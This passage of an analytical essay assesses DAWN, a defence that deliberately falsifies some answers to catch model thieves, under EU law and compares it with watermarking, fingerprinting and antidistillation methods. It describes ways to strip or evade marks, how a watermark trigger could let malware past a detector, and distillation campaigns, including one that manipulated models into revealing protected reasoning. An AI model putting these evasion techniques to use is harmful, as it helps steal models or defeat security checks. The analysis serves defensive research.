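Neither article mentions deliberate errors, so how the articles apply to DAWN must be inferred. The disclosure duty seems the clearer of the two. A provider that falsifies answers on purpose knows of a circumstance that affects accuracy, and instructions that omit it are hard to describe as complete. This is true even if the declared accuracy is correct, as it could be for a model that scores 98.1% with and without DAWN. The text does not require the provider to reveal which answers are false, so the provider could comply without giving up the key. However, thieves could also learn from the instructions that some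 answers are deliberately false.

It is less certain whether a high-risk system may contain deliberate errors at all. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* reproduces the Act's explanation that the appropriate level of accuracy depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. A provider could argue that losing a tenth of a point still leaves accuracy at an appropriate level, and that Article 15 calls for measures against "confidentiality attacks", which might include model extraction. The duty to be as resilient as possible to errors supports the opposite view, since DAWN adds errors that the provider could leave out. For a system that can injure someone, this seems the stronger argument, but no court or regulator appears to have considered it.

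These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Adding DAWN to an older system after the deadline might count as a significant change because it alters what clients receive, even though it leaves the model untouched.

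The Act's reach across the services in the table is uneven.

- **Medical imaging** will usually be high-risk. The Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, guidance from the German regulator, explains that AI in a regulated product qualifies if product law requires an outside body to assess it, and names medical devices as an example.
- **Fraud screening** of payments is usually exempt. Glacis' *Annex III Classification* quotes the Act's entry on credit scoring, which excludes systems "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". The exception has limits. William Fry's *High-risk AI in financial services* reads the Commission's draft guidelines as giving no such exclusion for pricing life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Essential Services* also lists systems that decide whether people are entitled to public benefits as high-risk.
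- **Photo tagging and film recommendation** would normally fall outside both high-risk groups, so a provider could add deliberate errors without breaching Articles 13 and 15.

### Antivirus software, medical devices and consumer law

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), covers hardware and software products, and its duties take effect in stages. *Important products with digital elements*, a copy of the relevant annex from the law firm Hannes Snellman, lists software that "searches for, removes, or quarantines malicious software" among the important products in class I. The essential requirements, reproduced in cyberresilienceact.eu's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, include a level of cybersecurity appropriate to the risks. Products must also reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" where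 the risk assessment makes this applicable.

These passages contain no rule about deliberately false verdicts. A vendor that uses DAWN knows that its detector will let through a fixed share of the malware it recognises, and malware authors can find such files by submitting variants. A regulator could call that a known exploitable vulnerability. The vendor could reply that the term refers to flaws that let an attacker into the software, and that every detector misses some files. The requirement of appropriate security seems harder to meet, because the weakness benefits the vendor and does nothing to protect the client.

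Medical software must satisfy both the AI Act and the rules for medical devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The Omnibus lets the Commission limit overlapping duties where product law protects people equally well, and the deadline for the acts that will do so is 2 August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Device law may therefore replace parts of Articles 13 and 15 of the AI Act for diagnostic software before those articles take effect.

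DAWN's deliberate errors would probably be hard to justify in a medical device. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 allows a device's risks only when they are acceptable in relation to the benefits to the patient. It also forbids manufacturers from misleading users by failing to tell them about a likely risk. The regulation doesn't discuss watermarks, but a deliberately false diagnosis benefits the manufacturer, and it is difficult to see what benefit to the patient could justify the risk.

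Whether deliberate errors break consumer law depends mainly on what the seller says or leaves out. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, and an omission can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices has a similar rule on misleading omissions, but it protects only consumers, not companies that buy API access. A vendor that advertises its answers as the model's best predictions while falsifying some of them takes an obvious legal risk under either rule. False verdicts from a consumer antivirus product could well influence a decision to buy, while three odd labels in a photo album probably would not.

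## Can a stolen model be recognised without giving false answers?

An owner who can't responsibly give false answers needs another identifying trait that a surrogate will inherit from the victim model. This could be a watermark that survives copying, a faint signal in the confidence scores, or a peculiarity the model already has. These methods avoid deliberate errors, but most have other drawbacks, and some could be more dangerous than DAWN in a malware detector.

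### Entangled watermarks

A thief copies only the behaviour that their queries reveal, which is why the mark in the two-input example vanished. Jia and colleagues therefore train the network to use the same features for marked and ordinary inputs. A thief who copies the ordinary behaviour then also copies part of the mark, even without sending a marked input.

They measure how well the two groups mix with the soft nearest neighbour loss. Inside a layer of the network, each input is a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. For each point i, the loss compares its closeness to its own group with its closeness to all points:

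loss = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log [ Σⱼ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/T) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/T) ].

Here N is the number of points, j runs over the other members of i's group, and k runs over all other points. The temperature T controls how quickly a point's influence falls with distance.

Suppose two marked inputs lie at 0 and 1 on a line, two ordinary ones lie at 10 and 11, and T = 1. Each point's only near neighbour belongs to its own group, so every fraction is almost 1 and the loss is about 0. If the marked inputs instead lie at 0 and 2 and the ordinary ones at 1 and 3, each point's nearest neighbours belong to the other group. The fractions drop to between 0.02 and 0.05, and the loss rises to about 3.4. A high loss means the groups overlap, so the owner trains the network to increase it.

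1. The owner picks a source class and a target class that look different, such as bags and T-shirts.
2. The owner adds a small pattern to pictures of bags and labels them "T-shirt". The pattern goes where the loss is most sensitive to it.
3. The network trains on several ordinary batches, then on one batch of marked bags and real T-shirts. For the mixed batch, the training subtracts κ times the soft nearest neighbour loss, summed over the layers, from the usual classification loss. The constant κ sets how much the owner values a robust mark over accuracy.

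The marked bags then activate many of the units that recognise T-shirts. The table compares this watermark with an ordinary one.

| Task | Ordinary mark on surrogate | Entangled mark on surrogate | Accuracy the victim model lost to entangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.31% | 65.68% | 0.12 points |
| Clothing images | 8.96% | 58.10% | 0.17 points |
| Spoken words | 3.55% | 41.65% | 0.61 points |
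| Clothing images, deeper network | 5.68% | 24.63% | 3.31 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.83% | 18.74% | 0.41 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.31% | 21.55% | 0.26 points |
| Average | 5.77% | 38.39% | 0.81 points |

The average loss of 0.81 points is higher than the maximum of 0.5 that Szyller and colleagues calculated for DAWN. In the million-file malware example, it would mean about 8,100 additional errors, compared with about 4,300 deliberate ones under DAWN. With the entangled watermark, though, the owner can look for the new errors before release and retrain, and they probably fall mainly on difficult inputs, where the model is less confident. But Jia and colleagues warn that entangling can make a deep network confuse the source and target classes, which would be the only classes in a two-class detector.

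Jia and colleagues claim ownership with 95% confidence after fewer than 100 queries. This is a far weaker standard than DAWN's, since one innocent model in twenty would be wrongly identified as stolen. The owner can easily strengthen the test by making more marked inputs, which don't have to come from clients. Suppose that an innocent model gives the target label to 10% of the marked inputs, independently of one another. If a copy gives it to about 19%, as the CIFAR-10 copy does, some 1,200 marked inputs would reduce the chance of wrongly identifying an innocent model to 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰, the overall limit that Szyller and colleagues set for DAWN. The owner doesn't need DAWN's stricter limit for each test, because there is one mark to check instead of a million.

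The independence assumption is doubtful, because all the marked inputs carry the same pattern. A horizontal line at the top of a handwritten 1 makes it look like a 7, so a model that was not stolen would also misread most inputs with that mark. Jia and colleagues choose the position of the pattern, and can also adjust the marked images, to avoid this.

Another test involved a thief who knows how the owner made the marked inputs, but not which two classes the owner chose. This thief guesses a pair and trains the surrogate to keep the two groups apart. On clothing images, the mark fell from 48.81% to 22.82% after a wrong guess and to 6.34% after a right one. Trying every ordered pair takes a lot of computation when there are ten classes, which allow 90 pairs, but a model with two classes has only two pairs to try.

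### MEA-Defender and later schemes

The watermark in *MEA-Defender* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2024) consists entirely of ordinary material. The owner uses a secret method to combine two images from different classes, for example by pasting part of a car into a picture of an aeroplane, and labels the result "bird".

- The model should stay accurate on ordinary inputs.
- It should label the secret combinations "bird", while its output for them stays statistically close to its output for cars and aeroplanes.
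- It should give any other combination of cars and aeroplanes one of its true labels, so that a curious thief doesn't set off the mark by accident.

These goals conflict, so an algorithm adjusts their weights during training. The surrogates repeated the mark on 83.25% of marked inputs on average, well above the 30% that Lv and colleagues require for a finding of theft. When the thief used a different network architecture, the average fell to 64.04%. In a similar comparison, the entangled watermark of Jia and colleagues reached only 3.37%. Jia and colleagues had tested it on a thief whose model had the same architecture as the victim's, which seems to have made both the model and the mark easier to copy.

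The mark may make the model less accurate. On CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues found that MEA-Defender reduced accuracy by more than 10%, which they blame on its complicated training objective, while the entangled watermark reduced it by 1.5%. Xu and colleagues found that MEA-Defender withstood most of their adaptive attacks better than the entangled watermark did, but still failed under some. Xiao and colleagues' removal attack, which disturbs the region between an ordinary image and its marked version, brought both marks below the level of unmarked models.

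Xiao and colleagues' scheme, class-feature watermarks, avoids that weakness. It adds a class of images unrelated to the task, so none of them has an ordinary counterpart and there is no boundary for a thief to disturb. Training also pulls these images close together inside the network, because extraction would otherwise scatter them. To predict whether a mark will survive, Xiao and colleagues measure the similarity between each layer's responses to marked and ordinary inputs. The layer where the responses are least similar limits how much of the mark can pass to the copy.

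These schemes require the owner to train the victim model in a special way. Jia and colleagues estimate that their method processes 1.5 to 2 times as much data as normal training. *Safe and Robust Watermark Injection with a Single OoD Image* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2023) instead describes how to mark a finished model with a few additional rounds of training. The owner replaces the original training data with a single unrelated photograph, cut into many rotated and recoloured pieces, then adds a pattern to some of the pieces and assigns them the target label. Yu and colleagues report that the mark survives fine-tuning, pruning and extraction. The method would suit a vendor that updates its detector often, provided that the vendor can accept a mark that trains the model to give the target label to inputs with the pattern.

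### When the watermark is a key for malware

With the watermarks of Jia and colleagues and of Yu and colleagues, any source-class input that carries the right pattern gets the target label. If the owner of a malware detector chose malicious files as the source class and "harmless" as the target label, the detector would pass any malware that carried the pattern, and anyone who learned the pattern could add it to every program they wrote. The pattern would seldom fail, since the victim models of Jia and colleagues gave the target label to between 88% and 99.9% of marked inputs on digits, clothing and speech.

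DAWN's false verdicts are less dangerous than a trained-in pattern if the secret leaks. A leaked trigger set lets only the listed files, and perhaps close variants, past the detector. A leaked secret key is worse because malware authors could then work out which versions of a program will pass. But the vendor can replace the key immediately, whereas removing a trained-in pattern requires retraining the model.

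Jia and colleagues say that their watermark depends on keeping the pattern secret, and Lv and colleagues have the owner keep the recipe for the combined images secret. That is reasonable when the only danger is that a thief removes the mark. In a malware detector, the secret must also be kept from everyone who writes malware. An employee may sell it. The judge has to send marked files to the suspect's service, where the accused can log them and look for what they have in common. A thief can also study the surrogate, which has learned part of the rule, for as long as necessary. Neural Cleanse, a tool that searches for hidden patterns, did not detect the entangled watermark in clothing classifiers, but a thief with more time and better tools might.

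The vendor could reduce the danger in two ways, neither of which the experiments above tested.

The judge tests the suspect model, so the mark doesn't have to work in the vendor's own service. The vendor can place a filter in front of the detector that flags every file containing the pattern. A leaked key would then work only on stolen copies. This fails if a slightly altered pattern gets past the filter and still triggers the model, or if the vendor ships the filter to clients' computers, where anyone can reverse-engineer it.

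The vendor can train the detector to label clean files containing the secret pattern as harmful, rather than harmful files as clean. If the pattern leaks, it then can't be used to get malware past the detector. Someone could still sabotage a rival by getting the pattern into its software so that the detector blocks it, but that requires access to the rival's files.

Other schemes don't fit a two-class detector. MEA-Defender needs two source classes and a different target class, so it would work only in a detector that also identifies the malware family. A class-feature watermark would need an extra class for unrelated files, and clients would need instructions on how to treat it. If clients let those files through, malware authors would have a reason to imitate them. None of these experiments used program files.

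*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) cites work on watermarks that protect against theft without making a model easier to fool. Until someone demonstrates this for malware detection, the objection to DAWN also applies to a trained-in trigger. The trigger causes clients no deliberate errors in normal use, but if it leaked, anyone who had it could cause an unlimited number.

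### A signal in the confidence scores

The owner can avoid triggers by hiding the mark in the probabilities. Charette, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Cosine Model Watermarking Against Ensemble Distillation*, add a small wave to them. The owner's secret key has three parts, namely a target class, a frequency f and a random direction v of length 1. For an input x, the service computes the projection p = v·x, a single number. It then changes the probability q of the target class to

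q̂ = (q + ε·(1 + cos(f·p))) / (1 + 2ε),

where ε sets the strength of the wave. The other classes share the opposite wave, so the probabilities still add up to 1.

If a malware detector with ε = 0.05 gives a file a harmfulness score of 0.93, the client sees a score between 0.845 and 0.936, depending on the file's projection. The verdict stays the same, because with two classes it can change only when the original score lies between 0.45 and 0.55. Charette and colleagues also train the model with the altered scores, which limits the loss of accuracy.

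To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the thief's stored queries, computes each query's projection, and looks for a regular wave at the secret frequency in the model's scores. About 100 usable answers were enough to detect the wave in a copy of one marked model.

The wave also survives an attack that defeats DAWN, in which the thief averages the answers of several services before training. In the earlier DAWN example, the false answer gave "bag" 0.70 and "coat" 0.07. If two rival services return the true probabilities for the same photograph, with 0.70 for coat and 0.03 for bag, the average is 0.49 for coat and 0.25 for bag, so the surrogate learns the right label and the mark is lost. Averaging across eight services reduces the wave to an eighth of its height, but Charette and colleagues could still detect it with about 1,000 answers.

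The method works only if both the owner's service and the thief's service return scores. If the owner's service returns only the winning class, its answers contain almost none of the wave. A thief who receives the scores can also ignore them and train on the winning class, which reduced accuracy only slightly in earlier experiments. A thief whose model has copied the wave can hide it by returning only the winning class to customers.

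Security services often need only a verdict, and their clients may use a stricter threshold than 0.5. A client who blocks files that score 0.9 or more would block the file above at its true score of 0.93 but let it through at 0.845. The owner's accuracy test at 0.5 would show no change, because both scores are above 0.5. The mark is therefore harmless only if the owner applies the wave after deciding the verdict and the client doesn't apply a threshold to the scores.

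### Recognising a model without marking it

Fingerprinting leaves the victim model unchanged. The owner looks for inputs to which the model and its copies respond in the same unusual way. Charette and colleagues describe a method in which the owner searches for adversarial examples that produce the same wrong answer in the victim model and in models trained on its outputs. These examples are useful as evidence only if they do not fool independent models.

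This condition is hard to meet, as the false claims against DAWN showed. Liu and colleagues conclude from a general analysis that defending ownership tests against false claims is as hard as preventing transferable adversarial examples. *FIT-Print* tests fingerprinting methods by making false claims against them. By the measure those methods use, the independent models looked about as similar to the accuser's model as genuine copies did, or more so.

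For a malware detector, this kind of fingerprint would be a set of malicious files that the detector fails to flag. Unlike a trained-in trigger, it creates no new weakness, but a leak would still give attackers files that evade the detector. The vendor should therefore fix the public detector as soon as it has the fingerprint, and keep a sealed copy of the old version for the judge. Surrogates trained before the fix would still share the old errors.

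Dataset inference, which Maini, Yaghini and Papernot proposed in 2021, tests whether a suspect model has learned from the owner's training data. A model usually places its own training examples further from the boundary between classes than other examples, and a surrogate inherits some of this distance through the victim model's answers. The judge can estimate the distance by adding noise to an input until the suspect changes its answer. If this consistently takes more noise for the owner's training examples than for comparable new ones, the judge infers theft.

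The method needs no watermark and no change to the service, but Szyller, Zhang, Liu and Asokan found that it can falsely accuse an independent model trained on different data from the same source. They also found that a thief can avoid detection by training the surrogate to resist adversarial examples. False accusations would be especially likely among antivirus vendors, since many of them train on the same widely shared malware. Showing that a competitor's model was trained on the owner's data proves little if the competitor obtained the same files lawfully.

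### Marks in the text of language models

A language model can change its wording without making a sentence false, which gives its owner more ways to hide a mark. In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. Before each token, the scheme uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" parts, and the model slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can detect the mark by counting the green tokens.

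If half the vocabulary is green, 10,000 tokens of unmarked text should contain about 5,000 green ones, with a standard deviation of 50. If a suspect model's text contains 5,500, that is ten standard deviations above chance. Counting green tokens can therefore detect a surrogate even if it has picked up only a weak preference for them.

In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues trained models on instructions and answers written by a watermarked model, and found traces of the watermark in the new models' behaviour. When they had access to a suspect model's weights, they could detect this training with a p-value below 10⁻⁵ even if only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

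A thief can weaken the mark by rewriting the text before training. Wang and Luan list word substitution, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back as ways to do this without changing the meaning. The rewriting requires extra computation. Unlike deliberate false answers, the mark doesn't mislead honest clients, and the owner can apply it to every answer. However, the mark doesn't work when the answer is only a verdict such as "harmful", because a client's software wouldn't accept a synonym. A security service could put the mark in the written explanation of an alarm, but a thief who wants only the verdicts would discard the explanation.

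### Answers that train a copy badly

Other researchers want to spoil copies of reasoning models instead of recognising them, as some defences do for classifiers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before giving the final answer. A surrogate learns much more from the trace than from the answer alone.

In *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), the owner uses a smaller "proxy student" in place of the thief's model to estimate which next token would harm a model trained on the trace. The owner then raises the odds of tokens that would increase the student's error on a later task, as long as those tokens are still plausible under the original model. For example, if the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, multiplying the odds of the less likely one by 2.2 raises its probability to about 0.6. Over thousands of tokens, such changes make the trace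 a worse training example. The researchers report that, at the same accuracy of the original model, models trained on these traces did much worse than those trained on normal ones.

A model can give the right final answer even when its reasoning trace is damaged. In tests of the method in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026), a model sometimes changed language in the middle of its reasoning about an English question and still answered correctly. Such damage is a problem for clients who check the steps before they trust the conclusion. The researchers call it "anti-distillation hacking" and want defences judged on whether clients can read and use the reasoning. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes rewriting the finished trace instead, aiming to keep its information while making it harder to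 learn from.

A thief can also train the surrogate further with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets rewards for good answers. According to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this easily breaks the protection. The experiments on antidistillation sampling used a surrogate with only half a billion parameters, so the effect on larger models may differ. But thieves already seem to work in several stages. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI, in a letter to a US House committee, described Chinese companies combining synthetic data, large-scale cleaning and "reinforcement-style preference optimisation".

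### What developers say about suspected copiers

AI companies usually call model extraction "distillation", a word that also covers the legitimate practice of training a small model on the outputs of one's own larger one. In February 2026, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also says it is developing safeguards to make its outputs less useful for illicit distillation without degrading the service for legitimate customers.

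DAWN's separate client records would not be enough at this scale. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 each, so a watermarking rate of 0.5% would leave about three false answers in each record. The owner would have to link thousands of accounts before it could prove anything, whereas Szyller and colleagues expected a few tens of accomplices at most.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation, to reduce the benefit of copying. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations as baseless and called distillation a neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

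Like DAWN restricted to flagged queries, this approach harms honest clients whom the provider wrongly suspects. Heavy users who test models systematically are the most exposed. The Frontier Model Forum's industry brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes copiers who ask a model to grade other models' answers and explain its criteria, but many honest developers also use language models as graders. The three US agencies report that copiers run quality checks to detect countermeasures, so they may notice the change.

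Altered answers also don't reach a thief who never contacts the provider. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign companies have bought logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. The provider has no reason to suspect those accounts, so the logs contain its normal answers. A text watermark in every client's answers would be in the logs and could still reach the surrogate.

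Such a mark could also help to settle who copied whom. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation that had manipulated its models into revealing their protected reasoning. OpenAI linked parts of the operation to people associated with Moonshot AI but offered no hard evidence, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes. A mark in a competitor's released model would show that it had learned from OpenAI's text, but not how the competitor got the text, which it might have bought or collected from the public web.

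The table compares these methods with DAWN. "Security services" means services that return a verdict on files, as a malware detector does.

| Method | False answers to honest clients | Retraining of the victim model | Survival of extraction | Fitness for security services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN | Yes, at the watermarking rate | No | Strong in most tests, lost after a second extraction | Poor, because every client gets wrong verdicts |
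| Entangled watermark | None on purpose, but 0.81 points less accuracy on average | Yes | 38% of the mark on average, much less with another architecture | Dangerous if the pattern means "harmless", safer if it means "harmful" |
| MEA-Defender | None on purpose, but over 10% less accuracy in one test | Yes | 83% on average, though a later attack removes it | Unsuitable for two classes |
| Class-feature watermark | None on purpose | Yes | At least 70%, even after that attack | Untested, and needs an additional class |
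| Cosine signal | Slightly wrong scores, rarely a wrong class | Yes, to limit the loss of accuracy | Good if both services return scores | Poor for bare verdicts and strict thresholds |
| Fingerprint | None | No | Varies with the method | Possible, but open to false claims |
| Dataset inference | None | No | Often, but a thief can evade it | Poor, because vendors share training files |
| Text watermark | None, only different wording | No | Good unless the thief rewrites the text | Only for written explanations |
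| Antidistillation sampling | None on purpose, but the reasoning may suffer | No | Leaves no mark to find, and further training undoes the damage | None for bare verdicts |
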